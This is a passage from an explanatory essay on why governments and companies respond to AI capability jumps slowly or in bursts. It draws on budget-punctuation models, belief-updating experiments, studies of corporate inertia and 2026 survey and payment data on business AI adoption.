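The partial response matters as much as the threshold. If the organization could answer 50% of the pressure at once instead of 20%, the total would climb from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and level off at 2, below the threshold. Its response would settle at 1 per quarter, equal to the signal, with a small constant backlog. In general, a steady signal S produces a burst only if S divided by the fraction answered at once exceeds the threshold. A department with a reasonably large discretionary fund might therefore avoid the burst without changing the rules that slow big decisions.

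A backlog can also disappear. If the third signal in the example had been −1, say because testers withdrew an earlier result, the total would have dropped to 0.44 and the response to 0.09. The organization would then have saved money by reacting slowly.

Jones and Baumgartner ran the model for a million periods at a time, with signals drawn from a normal distribution. A higher threshold always raised the kurtosis, and a larger partial response always lowered it. When the partial response reached 100%, the kurtosis was 3 whatever the threshold. The run they compared with American budgets had a threshold of three standard deviations and a partial response of 40%. It produced a distribution with a tall peak, long tails and a kurtosis of 371.

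### Is friction enough?

Jones and Baumgartner judged that the real budget chart still had a sharper peak and fatter tails than the simulated one. Kurtosis suggests the opposite, since it was 371 for the simulation and 85 for real budget authority, although the 85 leaves out the largest changes. Their judgment depends on the shape of the tails. In 2006, Jones and colleagues returned to the model and found that the simulated changes had an exponential tail, which is thinner than the power curve that fit real budgets.

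They concluded that friction explains why governments seldom make moderate changes but not why the largest changes are so large. They thought the missing factor was urgency, which spreads as officials come to agree that a problem cannot wait and brings a few issues far more money than the signals alone would have. They acknowledged that they couldn't confirm this directly. The explanation also depends on telling an exponential tail from a power function, which Fatke's tests could not do. Unless someone measures urgency separately, for example from internal messages sent before the money moves, the term risks being another name for a large increase.

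Fat tails may also arise without friction. In *A Really Simple Explanation of Policy Punctuations*, Prange and Serritzlew simulated a world of "beggars" who request money and "philanthropists" who give it. Money was limited. Beggars whose requests failed could look for another philanthropist, and those who ran out of savings closed down. Every input was normally distributed, and nobody overweighted any signal. Averaged over 960 versions of the simulation, the L-kurtosis of changes in a small part of this world was 0.203, compared with 0.123 for a normal distribution and more than 0.5 for American budgets. Competition for limited money seems enough to produce mild punctuations, but not the stronger ones in real budgets.

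Exchange rates give more direct evidence that the way people decide matters. Some governments let markets set the value of their currency, while others set it themselves. In the Policy Agendas Project's podcast interview *Dr. Derek Epp on Collective Decision Making*, the political scientist Derek Epp reports a profound difference between the two: markets produce fewer punctuations, or sudden large changes. Both procedures set the same quantity, but the comparison is not a clean experiment, because governments that hold a rate steady do so on purpose, and the countries that choose this policy may differ in other ways.

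### Why a sudden jump should get through

The threshold model explains why an organization ignores a stream of modest AI news and then spends a great deal, but not why it would underreact to a capability jump. If a signal of 4 arrived all at once in the first quarter, it would exceed the threshold of 2.5, and the organization in the example would respond with 4 immediately. Under the cube it would respond with 64, which is a large overreaction.

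The simulations also include few sudden jumps, because they draw their signals from a bell curve. A signal more than four standard deviations from the mean arrives about once in 16,000 periods. The bursts in the simulated record come mostly from ordinary news that has piled up.

So something else must hold back the response to a jump. Perhaps the jump shows up in an indicator that the organization barely watches. If the security office gives AI capability a weight of 0.05 where 0.2 would be right, a signal of 4 registers as 1, which is below the threshold, and the office responds with 0.20. The missing 3 never enters the backlog, because the office didn't notice it. This explanation doesn't easily fit organizations that discuss a jump at length and still leave their budgets alone, since they have noticed it. It could hold for them only if the people who talk about AI and the people who write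 the budget watch different things.

A jump may also arrive after the organization has set its budget. In the model, this means the threshold changes with the calendar. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 while the budget is open and 6 once it closes, and a signal of 4 arrives just after closing. The organization responds with 0.80 that quarter and, with no further news, 0.64 the next. Then the budget reopens, and because the remaining 2.56 is just above the lower threshold, the organization spends all of it. The response is completed two quarters late, in a quarter with no news. If closed budgets are what hold responses back, large changes in AI spending should cluster in budget season, whatever the date of the news.

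Finally, a jump competes with other problems for attention. Jones and Baumgartner describe political leaders as attending to many topics one at a time, so that each gets too much attention when its turn comes and too little otherwise. Albert-László Barabási's work on email, which Jones and colleagues discuss, suggests that some topics may wait a very long time. If people answered messages in order of arrival or at random, very long delays would be rare. When they answer the most urgent first, most replies go out quickly but a few messages wait extremely long. A capability jump with no deadline could easily wait that long, especially in an agency recovering from a data breach or facing budget cuts.

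These explanations are compatible, but all of them are inferred from research on other subjects, and nobody has yet compared them using organizations' responses to AI news. Each has a different remedy. An agency that doesn't watch AI needs better information, while one that heard the news in time but had closed its budget needs a way to move money before the next one.

### Strong evidence and cautious beliefs

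People may also underestimate a strong signal before any institution gets in the way. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) tested this with decks of cards in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. Each of 500 participants learned the contents of two decks. For example, one might hold 202 diamonds and 135 spades, and the other 135 diamonds and 202 spades. A computer picked a deck at random, drew one card and showed its suit. Participants then gave the probability that the card came from each deck, and better answers improved their chance of a bonus.

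The correct answer depends on the strength S of the card, which is the logarithm of how many times as likely that suit is to come from one deck as from the other. A diamond is 202/135, or about 1.5, times as likely to come from the first deck, so S is about 0.4 and the correct answer is 60%. The experiment used 16 strengths, from 0.02, which is almost uninformative, to 3, which justifies 95% confidence.

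Almost everyone moved in the right direction, and stronger cards moved people further. But they didn't move people as much further as they should have. Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. The average followed the curve

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

which crosses the correct value at cards that justify 64% confidence. On this curve, a card that justifies 55% leads people to say about 56%, and a card that justifies 95% leads them to say only about 88%. Earlier card experiments had mostly found underreaction, but they had hardly ever used cards that justified less than 60%.

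Augenblick and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing a signal's direction from its strength. People can easily tell that drawing a diamond points to the deck with more diamonds, but they struggle to judge how strongly. Because they know their estimate is rough, they move it toward a middle value, which is too high for weak signals and too low for strong ones. The effect was larger among participants with less practice and those who did worse on a short test of careful reasoning.

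The same pattern appeared in settings less like math problems. When 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning, they overreacted to first-quarter baskets, which matter little, and underreacted to fourth-quarter ones. Over about 20 years, investors' forecasts, as implied by the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moved too much months before the options expired. In the last two weeks before expiry, when each day's news was most informative, the forecasts moved by the right amount or too little.

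A manager who reads about a capability jump is often in a similar position, knowing that AI has improved but not by how much for the company's own work. Caution of this size can matter if a decision depends on a cutoff. A board that approves large purchases only when it is 90% sure of the benefit would approve at 95% and refuse at 88%. But the effect is too small to prevent a response to a large jump. If the organization in the four-quarter example perceived signals at two thirds of their strength, a signal of 3 would count as 2 and miss the threshold, while a signal of 4 would count as about 2.7 and still pass. This comparison is rough because the two scales are different.

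Other findings may apply more directly to AI news. In the card experiments, people reacted less to several signals than to one signal of the same total strength. If managers react the same way, a year of modest AI announcements would change their minds less than one dramatic announcement of equal total strength, and some of the evidence would never join any backlog. The theory also assumes that people know which way the news points, and it predicts that they respond less when they don't. A hospital that hears that AI has become much better at reading scans may not know whether to hire fewer radiologists or more people to check the machine's work, so it may do neither.

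Other experiments suggest the opposite bias. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that participants underreacted when they inferred the present state but overreacted to the same kind of information when they revised forecasts. A manager could therefore underreact when judging whether AI can do the company's work now, yet overreact when forecasting its effect on revenue. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, built a model of limited attention that predicts overreaction when the setting is complex and the signals are noisy, which describes AI news fairly well. All these experiments study what individuals believe rather than what organizations spend, so the case for underreaction to a jump is stronger for institutions than for the beliefs of the people in them.

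### Complexity and capacity

Epp and Baumgartner (2017), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Budget Punctuations*, found that extreme spending changes were more likely in complex policy areas, which are harder for governments to follow, and less likely where governments were better equipped to follow them. Both effects held when the researchers separated slow demographic trends from sudden events.

In the podcast, Epp calls old age a simple problem because governments know how many old people there are and how many there will be next year. Epp calls shark attacks a complex problem, though a much smaller one, because governments cannot predict when they will happen. Capacity is the ability to make sense of information, which comes from research staff, support for legislators, and full-time legislators. American states with part-time, nonprofessional legislatures had more punctuations, which Epp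 interprets as overcorrection after a period of neglect.

An agency's analytical capacity can affect several parts of the threshold model. Analysts who follow a subject reduce cognitive and information costs, and they can correct the weights the agency gives its indicators. An agency that understands a problem can also make sensible small changes early, which raises the partial response and keeps the backlog low. Capacity does less to reduce decision costs, because a committee still has to agree even when the analysis is good.

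AI capability is complex in Epp's sense because experts disagree about how fast it is growing, and its effect on any one office varies from task to task. If the pattern carries over, agencies with few people who can judge AI should have the longest periods of little budget change, followed by the largest late increases. This prediction is an extrapolation, and a stable budget would not prove that an agency with more experts had done better, because a budget that never responds to AI progress is also stable.

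Capacity also affects where an organization gets its information. Epp points out that legislators without research staff depend on what interest groups choose to tell them. An agency without AI specialists may similarly learn about a capability jump mainly from companies that sell AI. If its leaders discount the news because of its source, they will give accurate information much less weight than it deserves.

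## Do companies change their spending more readily than governments?

Most of the evidence for institutional friction comes from legislatures, committees and budget offices. Ritchie, in *Resistance to change in government*, doubts that theory or evidence supports the common assumption that companies respond to news more readily than governments do. People assume this because a chief executive can usually move money without a public vote, and a company that waits too long may lose customers to a rival. But formal procedures may help a new idea along as well as block it, and calling governments too cautious assumes that companies judge risk correctly, which recent economic history makes hard to believe. Government departments are also much larger than the average company, so some of the apparent difference may come from size.

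### Spending by 1,200 companies

In *Punctuated Equilibria in the Private Sector and the Stability of Market Systems*, Epp (2015) examined the spending of more than 1,200 private firms and found the same pattern as in public budgets, with many tiny changes and a few enormous ones. The pattern was about as strong in firms as in governments, and Epp concluded that the private sector is, on average, no less resistant to change.

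Governments may take on the hardest problems, which would make their spending look jumpier on average even if they handled information just as well as companies. Epp can't rule this out, but has compared public and private organizations that do the same job. In an interview with the Policy Agendas Project, Epp reports about the same level of punctuation at the U.S. Postal Service as at its private competitors UPS and FedEx. Among universities, the private ones had the more extreme pattern, with longer quiet periods and more radical changes.

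As with government budgets, the distribution of changes in company spending doesn't show whether the changes were proportionate. Much company spending is lumpy, as when a firm builds a factory once a decade. Some government spending is lumpy too, but lumpy spending may not be equally common in both.

The shape of the distribution of spending changes also doesn't measure speed. Companies may well adjust faster than agencies because their regular budget cycle is shorter, even though their spending also moves in bursts.

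### Agreeing and adding up

Epp attributes the similarity to how both kinds of organization decide. Corporate directors and legislators deliberate as a group and have to settle on one allocation. In a market, thousands of buyers and sellers decide for themselves, and the price combines their decisions.

Suppose nine people each control $1 million and follow the same test of AI capability, on which the score starts at zero and rises by 10 points a year. The most eager person will spend the money once the score reaches 10, the next once it reaches 20, and so on up to 90. If each person decides alone, spending rises by $1 million every year for nine years. Now suppose the same nine people, with the same thresholds, must vote on whether to spend all $9 million or nothing. They spend nothing until a majority is convinced in the fifth year, and then they spend it all. If the decision has to be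 unanimous, they spend it in the ninth year.

With a vote, the budget also doesn't reflect support that falls short of a majority. It is zero in the first year, when one of the nine people favors spending, and still zero in the fourth, when four do. A committee can reduce this problem by compromising on a partial sum, which brings its spending closer to that of the nine separate decision makers.

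Adding up judgments also allows errors to cancel out. If 100 people each estimate a quantity with a typical error of 20 points, and their errors are independent, the error of their average is only about 2 points. But people who read the same news and copy one another make similar mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.25, the average is off by about 10 points, and adding more people barely helps. Epp raises the same concern in the interview, saying that voters and investors influence one another, which is how herds form and bubbles grow. *The Instability of Markets* (Hogg, Huberman and Youssefmir, 1995) found in a theoretical model that linking stable markets together makes instability more likely. Stock prices also have punctuations, although far fewer than budgets do.

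Epp's article uses three case studies as natural experiments, following the same output through periods when a deliberating body controlled it and periods when a market did. Market control made abrupt changes much smaller. Epp's later book, *The Structure of Policy Change*, covers several such areas, including airline deregulation, exchange rates and regional cap-and-trade programs, in which a government limits total pollution and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Major disruptions in these areas were very rare.

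Following one output over time is a better test than comparing a share price with a defense budget, because the thing measured stays the same. But governments choose when to hand control to a market, and they may do so when conditions are changing for other reasons. Those conditions could explain some of the difference.

Epp points out that this is not an argument for privatization, because a private firm still deliberates about its own budget. An organization could imitate a market more closely by letting many people each spend a share of the money. Epp imagines a Congress in which each member allocates a fixed sum and the federal budget is the total, but doesn't expect anyone to try it soon and thinks questions of fairness will always need debate. A company could do something similar on a small scale by giving each department a sum to spend on AI tools without approval.

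After a jump in AI capability, total business spending on AI across an economy could rise fairly smoothly even if each company's spending moved in bursts, because the total combines many companies' decisions. If companies watched one another and acted together, the total would also move in a burst.

### How companies divide their capital

A large company divides its capital, the money for buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets, among its business units. *How to Put Your Money Where Your Strategy Is* (2012), by Stephen Hall, Dan Lovallo and Reinier Musters of the consulting firm McKinsey, studied more than 1,600 American companies over 15 years. The correlation between the capital a unit received one year and the next averaged 0.92. For a third of the businesses it was 0.99, so last year's figure predicted this year's almost perfectly.

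A high correlation between one year's amounts and the next year's does not necessarily show extreme inertia, because it is easy to get when units differ in size. Suppose five units receive $10 million, $20 million, $50 million, $100 million and $200 million, and the next year they receive $15 million, $10 million, $65 million, $70 million and $260 million. Every unit's capital has changed by at least 30%, yet the correlation is 0.97 because the large units are still large. Investment looks much less steady when it is measured against a company's size. Among American listed companies from 1963 to 2020, the correlation between one year's investment rate and the next year's was 0.34. The median rate was 13% of existing capital, but the average was 24% because a minority of companies invest very heavily in some years.

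The McKinsey study also found that the third of companies that moved the most capital between units had annual shareholder returns about 30% higher than the third that moved the least. Moving capital may have helped, or successful companies may have had more promising places to move it. McKinsey also sells advice on such decisions.

One common explanation for why executives keep spreading money in familiar proportions is office politics. The heads of weak units lobby for their share, and the chief executive gives in to keep the peace. Dan Lovallo, David Bardolet and Craig Fox tested another explanation in *Corporate Capital Allocation* (2011). People dividing something among several options tend to start from an even split and adjust too little, so the result depends on how the list of options is drawn up.

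In experiments, experienced managers divided a hypothetical company's capital among its units. They gave a business more money in total when it was shown as several units than when it was shown as one. Nobody was lobbying them, so politics can't explain the result. In data on real American companies, a unit's share of capital fell as the number of units in the company rose, which is consistent with the experiments.

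A company that splits $90 million evenly among three units gives each $30 million. If its organization chart shows one of those units as three smaller ones, an even split among the resulting five gives each $18 million. The divided business now receives $54 million, although the business itself has not changed. Real managers adjust for size and prospects, so their allocations fall somewhere between an even split and a sensible one.

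If managers' habit of dividing money evenly carries over to AI, the effect of a capability jump on spending will depend partly on whether AI has its own line in the budget. The habit doesn't help AI unless it has a line, and then AI may get about the same share as other items, which could be too little or too much. A finance team could raise total AI spending without any news about AI by listing it separately under research, customer service and software. This is a guess, because the experiments were about dividing capital among business units.

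### Bursts of change

Besides their spending, companies can change their strategy, structure and distribution of power. Michael Tushman and Elaine Romanelli argued in 1985 that these changes come in bursts, separated by long periods of small adjustments. They tested this on American minicomputer makers in *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium* (1994). Most of the fundamental transformations happened quickly and affected most or all of a company's activities at once. Small changes did not add up to a transformation. Companies were more likely to transform after a major change in their surroundings or the arrival of a new chief executive.

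The results were more mixed in banking, a calmer industry. *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation* (Wischnevsky and Damanpour, 2005) repeated the test on 50 American bank holding companies between 1975 and 1995 and found that transformation without a burst was also common. Bursts were more likely when a bank hired an outside chief executive or when regulation changed sharply. Severe losses made transformation less likely. The banks that changed in a burst did not perform significantly better or worse afterward.

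Some companies seem to avoid the pattern. Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The art of continuous change*, accepted that the burst model dominated academic work but argued that many firms compete by changing all the time. Among the computer businesses they compared, the more successful ones ran many low-cost experiments on possible futures and moved from one project to the next on a regular schedule, instead of waiting for an event to force them. In the threshold model, such experiments and schedules would raise the partial response and keep the backlog small.

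### Hospitals and savings banks after 1982

Firms' responses to a shock are easier to see when it hits a whole industry on a known date. *Organizational Environments in Flux* (Haveman, Russo and Meyer, 2001) studies two such shocks, both in California in 1982. It covers 119 nonprofit hospitals from 1978 to 1991 and all 216 of the state's savings and loan associations, banks that mostly financed homes, from 1977 to 1986.

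The shock threatened the hospitals. California made them compete on price and ended a review process that had protected them from new competitors, while Medicare switched from reimbursing their costs to paying a fixed rate for each diagnosis. The savings and loans gained an opportunity, because new laws let them put much more of their money into consumer loans, commercial loans and commercial property. They also faced more competition from banks, however.

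Haveman and her colleagues counted how many of 135 kinds of service each hospital offered, and found that the number fell immediately and then rose slowly. They put the time needed to pass the old level at about five years, which may be too short. In their estimates, the yearly pressure on services turns from negative to positive at five years, but about 92% of the previous year's services also carry over, so earlier losses last beyond that point. On those figures, a typical hospital would have lost around seven services by the fourth year and would have needed between eight and nine years in total to return to its old level.

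The savings and loans, by contrast, moved money into new lines of business immediately, and the extra push faded within about three years.

Hospitals and savings and loans both changed their leaders slowly. The rate at which they replaced chief executives did not jump after 1982, but it then rose each year by about 10% among hospitals and 24% among savings and loans. The increase among savings and loans clearly came from promoting insiders, not from hiring outsiders. Hospitals that replaced their chief executive early earned higher returns for about five years, though the new executives may not have been the cause, since boards that acted quickly may have been better in other ways.

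The savings and loans also show that a fast response may not be a proportionate one. Haveman and colleagues found that expanding into new lines of business after deregulation improved financial results, but their data end in 1986. More than 1,000 savings and loans across the country failed between 1986 and 1995. High interest rates had already badly weakened many of them, but risky investments that the new laws allowed made the losses much worse.

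A law should be easier to respond to than a jump in AI capability, because legislators debate it in public and it takes effect on a known date. Even so, the people affected often misjudge the consequences. After the breakup of the telephone company AT&T, two participants in the case argued in 1983 that AT&T had come out ahead of the regional companies split off from it. About 18 months later, they wrote in a second article that state regulators had unexpectedly stepped in and that the regional companies would do better. AI news has no effective date, and its consequences for any one company are at least as hard to foresee.

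### Polaroid and the newspapers

A company can also shift its research spending to a new technology without adapting its business to it. *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (2000), by Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti, describes a well-known example, the history of digital imaging at Polaroid. Polaroid sold instant cameras cheaply and made its profit on film. It began working on electronic imaging in the early 1980s, and by 1989 digital imaging took up 42% of its research and development spending. By 1992 its engineers had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera.

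Polaroid's senior managers readily paid for the research. But they believed that customers wanted printed photographs and that the company could not make money on equipment alone. A digital camera used no film, so they kept looking for a product that would fit the existing business. Polaroid did not sell its digital camera until 1996, when many competitors were already in the market, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2001. In 1989, its research budget would have made its response look strong and early.

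Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), a study of how newspapers responded to the internet, distinguishes resource rigidity from routine rigidity. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* describes resource rigidity as a failure to change where money goes, and routine rigidity as a failure to change the processes that use the money. Managing Research Library's *Resource rigidity* gives Gilbert's two causes of resource rigidity. A company depends on its existing customers and investors, so it tends to fund what they want. A company that already dominates its market also has little reason to invest in something that would undercut its position.

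Newspaper managers overcame resource rigidity when they came to see the internet as a threat to the printed paper, and they found money that had been hard to find when they saw it only as an opportunity. The same fear made their routines more rigid. Managing Research Library's *Organizational inertia* lists the effects Gilbert proposed, including senior managers taking over decisions and people experimenting less. The newspapers tended to reproduce the printed paper online, with the same staff habits and kinds of advertising.

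In the threshold model, a threat is a signal strong enough to overcome friction, but a threatened company may respond by spending money on doing the old work in the old way. A company frightened by an AI capability jump might buy licenses for everyone and let the head office decide how to use them, even though only the people doing the work know the best uses. This extrapolates from newspapers, and a small group of companies in one industry is weak evidence for Gilbert's stronger claim that a sense of threat is both necessary and sufficient to release money.

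The California hospitals look like a counterexample, since they responded to a threat by cutting services. The difference may be in the kind of threat: newspapers could respond to the internet by investing in a new product, whereas price competition and fixed payment rates gave hospitals a reason to cut costs. A shortage of money is a less likely explanation, because the hospitals' returns rose at first and the gain took about four years to disappear.

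One remedy is to separate the new work from the old. Gilbert (2006), in *Change in the presence of residual fit*, followed one newspaper company that set up a distinct unit for digital publishing. Head office could still see digital publishing as a threat, and so kept funding it, while people in the new unit saw an opportunity and were free to experiment.

Employees' interests can also hold back change. In Dow and Perotti's theory (*Resistance to change*, 2013), a radical change creates winners and losers inside a company. The losers can resist when loyal customers will protect the company from the consequences for a while. If the company then adapts only halfway, the winners may leave to start new firms, which have no loyal customers but also no employees resisting the change. An industry can therefore respond to a new technology through the growth of new firms and the decline of old ones,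 even when its established companies do not respond. A study that follows only existing firms would miss this. It happens less in government, because people can't start a competitor to an agency such as the tax office.

### Pressure from stock analysts

Publicly traded companies also answer to analysts, who publish profit forecasts and recommend buying or selling shares. Mary Benner studied analysts' reports from the years when digital photography and internet telephone service were displacing older technologies. Analysts paid more attention to established companies' plans for extending the old technology than to their plans for the new one, and they viewed the old-technology plans more favorably. According to *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014), Benner also suggests that companies in such a transition face especially strong pressure and therefore cut their capital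 and research spending.

Rahmandad and colleagues explain why such pressure can do harm. Capability, such as a skilled workforce, builds up slowly and declines without upkeep, while effort spent on selling brings in revenue at once. Suppose a team's revenue is the square root of the product of its skill and its weekly hours of selling, and its skill gradually settles at its weekly hours of training. A team that sells for 70 hours a week and trains for 30 earns about 46. If it switches to 50 hours of each, revenue first drops to about 39 because the team is selling less with the same skill, and an analyst who looked at the first quarter would see a 15% fall. As skill rises to 50, revenue climbs to 50.

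In a survey that Rahmandad and colleagues cite, 78% of managers admitted to giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. Yet most large studies find that companies that meet analysts' expectations do better afterward, and some find this even when companies cut research to meet them. Rahmandad and colleagues explain both findings with a model that has a tipping point. A company with plenty of capability can trim its investment in a bad quarter and recover. Below a certain level of capability, each cut weakens the company, which causes another shortfall and another cut. Larger or longer shocks make this decline more likely.

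Pressure from the stock market may hold back a company's response to AI, but it doesn't have to do lasting damage. It is also imprecise. Kling, in *Preston McAfee on big firms*, quotes the argument that a market can only do nothing, move the share price or the interest rate, replace the managers or dissolve the company. That is too little to steer thousands of people, and the market doesn't visibly react to most of a company's routine decisions.

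### Learning from failures

Polaroid became a classic case because it failed, and readers of its history know that digital cameras won, which its managers in 1992 could not. The history shows how a belief about film blocked a finished product, which no chart of budget changes could reveal. But we can't tell from it how often slow companies fail, because nobody wrote matching histories of the slow companies that did fine.

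Suppose 100 companies hear about a new technology. Eighty wait, and ten of those fail (12.5%). Twenty move quickly, and five fail (25%). The companies that waited failed half as often, but a researcher who studies only the 15 failures will find that two thirds of them waited, and may conclude that waiting is dangerous.

The bias is worse when the technology disappoints. Companies that ignored a product that never sold have no failure to explain, so books about inertia seldom mention them. To learn whether slowness hurt companies like Polaroid, a researcher would have to choose technologies by how promising they looked at the time, include those that later failed, and follow every company that had reason to respond.

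## What have companies done with their money after recent AI advances?

Economy-wide surveys avoid the bias of studying only failed companies because they also include firms that ignored a technology and did fine. Statistical offices in the United States and Britain have asked firms about AI in such surveys since 2023, and some business payment processors publish records of what their customers buy.

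Estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several. In a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI, but 36% of them worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp, which sells expense software, found that 55.9% of its American customers paid for AI in September. The U.S. Census Bureau, which samples employers of every size, put the share using AI at 19.8% in early May. Because these figures describe different populations, the useful evidence is how each one changes over time.

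### Official surveys of AI use

The Census Bureau sends its survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers only once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% had (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and this change in wording raised the share to about 18%. In October 2026 the bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

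*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, Kent Applied's copy of the official data, includes the 24 comparable surveys between the two changes. Over that period, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. It never rose by more than 1.1 points from one survey to the next, and it once fell by 1.4 points, so noise could hide a small jump. A twelve-week average, which includes every business in the rotation once, shows the trend more clearly.

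| Twelve weeks ending | Average share of firms using AI | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| January 25, 2026 | 17.9% | |
| April 19, 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 |
| July 12, 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 |
| October 4, 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 |

The series rises faster over time, with no sudden jump. New technologies often spread faster as more firms use them, because users persuade others. In the usual S-shaped model, growth is proportional to the share of users multiplied by the share of non-users, which would make the last rise in the table about 15% larger than the first. It was almost two and a half times as large, so something else probably changed. Better AI models and lower prices are plausible causes, but these data can't separate their effects.

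The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June. TechInformed, reporting on a working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, says that just over 20% of firms in the last quarter of 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and slightly more than 21% did. News that arrived during either six-month period had little visible effect on the share of firms using AI.

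More firms then used AI than had planned to. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of firms that expected to use AI within six months never exceeded 23%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October, 24.6% were using it. This is the best sign in the official data that the advances of 2026 changed firms' behavior, but the 1.6-point gap is small, and firms have misjudged their future use before. In 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

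British firms show a similar rise. For *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade interviewed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January 7 and April 21, 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 32% of them used AI, up from 16% a year earlier. Two survey waves are too few to show whether the increase was gradual or sudden. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has surveyed firms with ten or more employees more often, and the share using AI rose steadily from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026.

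AI use became much more common among firms but only slightly more extensive within them. British firms that used AI had an average of 1.4 kinds of AI technology in 2023 and 1.6 in 2026, and only 10% of those firms described their use as extensive. In the United States, 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a special Census questionnaire from the winter of 2025–26.

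### Payments for AI

Payments are better evidence of a response than survey answers because they show that a company has spent money. Ramp uses card and bill payments to measure the share of its customers that pay for an AI product each month. These customers are well ahead of the average firm. In March 2026, 50.4% of them paid for AI, while the government estimated that 18.9% of firms used it, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026). Ramp's measure leaves out free tools, AI features inside other software, and how heavily a firm uses what it buys, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

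The Federal Reserve Bank finds one jump in Ramp's series on the share of firms paying for AI, in the months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and steady growth since then. Month by month, though, the growth alternated between climbs and pauses. The share rose from 35% in March 2025 to 44.8% in October, about 1.4 points a month, then stayed at 45% in November. It climbed to 50.4% by March 2026 and 56% by July, but only to 56.8% by October. Ramp changed its method in June, which may account for part of the summer's rise.

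In *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025), Ramp noted that the 2025 rise in adoption had coincided with a big improvement in the models, and judged that the effect had faded. That would mean firms respond to an advance over several months and then stop. But Google and Anthropic both released leading models in November, when adoption was flat, and it began rising again afterward. This could be because firms take a few months to buy after a release, or it could be chance, since the record contains only two or three such cycles.

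Firms switched AI suppliers much faster than they started buying AI. Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) reports that the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in March 2026, its largest monthly rise on record. A month later it reached 34.4%, while OpenAI's share fell 2.9 points to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). A year earlier, only 7% had paid Anthropic. Switching suppliers seldom requires the finance chief's approval, so these swings fit the idea that companies are slow to act mostly because they need internal agreement.

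### How much firms spend

The payment index counts a firm that buys one subscription the same as a firm that runs its whole software department on AI, but spending varies widely. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, using Ramp's data, that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026. Firms in the top 10% spent $801, and the top 1% spent a median of $10,200. At these monthly rates, a company with 200 employees would pay about $39,000 a year at the median and more than $24 million in the top 1%.

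Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from firms. Most of these are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. A change of plan at a few hundred companies can therefore move the total while most firms do nothing. This may be why customer service teams' share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. A few large chatbot projects could have caused the increase.

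The typical firm spent more on AI as 2026 went on. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put the median at $11.38 per employee around the middle of the year. That was more than 40% higher than a few months earlier, but the increase was less than five dollars a month. Percentages are even less informative when spending starts near zero. Capital on Tap, a British business credit card company, reports that small firms' spending on AI coding tools rose 22-fold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, but it doesn't report how little they spent at first.

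Falling prices also make spending data harder to interpret. Between March and late summer 2026, the average price that Ramp's customers paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 to $0.68, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, so the same money bought about 70% more text. Spending per employee in the top 1% fell by 9.7% in August. Ramp attributed part of that drop to engineers' holidays and part to cheaper models, which some companies had made the default for all staff. A company can spend less while using more AI, so a drop in spending doesn't necessarily mean it has lost interest.

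Total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October, but this does not show that individual firms changed their spending gradually. The small increase could be the sum of many abrupt changes in different directions. Applying the test that scholars use on government budgets would require the yearly change in each firm's AI spending, and so far Ramp has published only totals, medians and shares.

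### Jobs and results

Most firms report that AI hasn't changed how many people they employ. In a US Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, and 95.7% said the same two years later, Tabarrok reports. The rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. In Britain, the ONS found that among firms that used AI to improve their operations, 63% reported no change in headcount, 6% a decrease and 1% an increase.

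*Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026), a study by Ramp, matched payment records to workforce data for more than 21,000 American firms and found that firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10%, including entry-level jobs. AI may not have caused the hiring, because growing firms tend to buy more of everything. Ramp also has a commercial interest in business spending.

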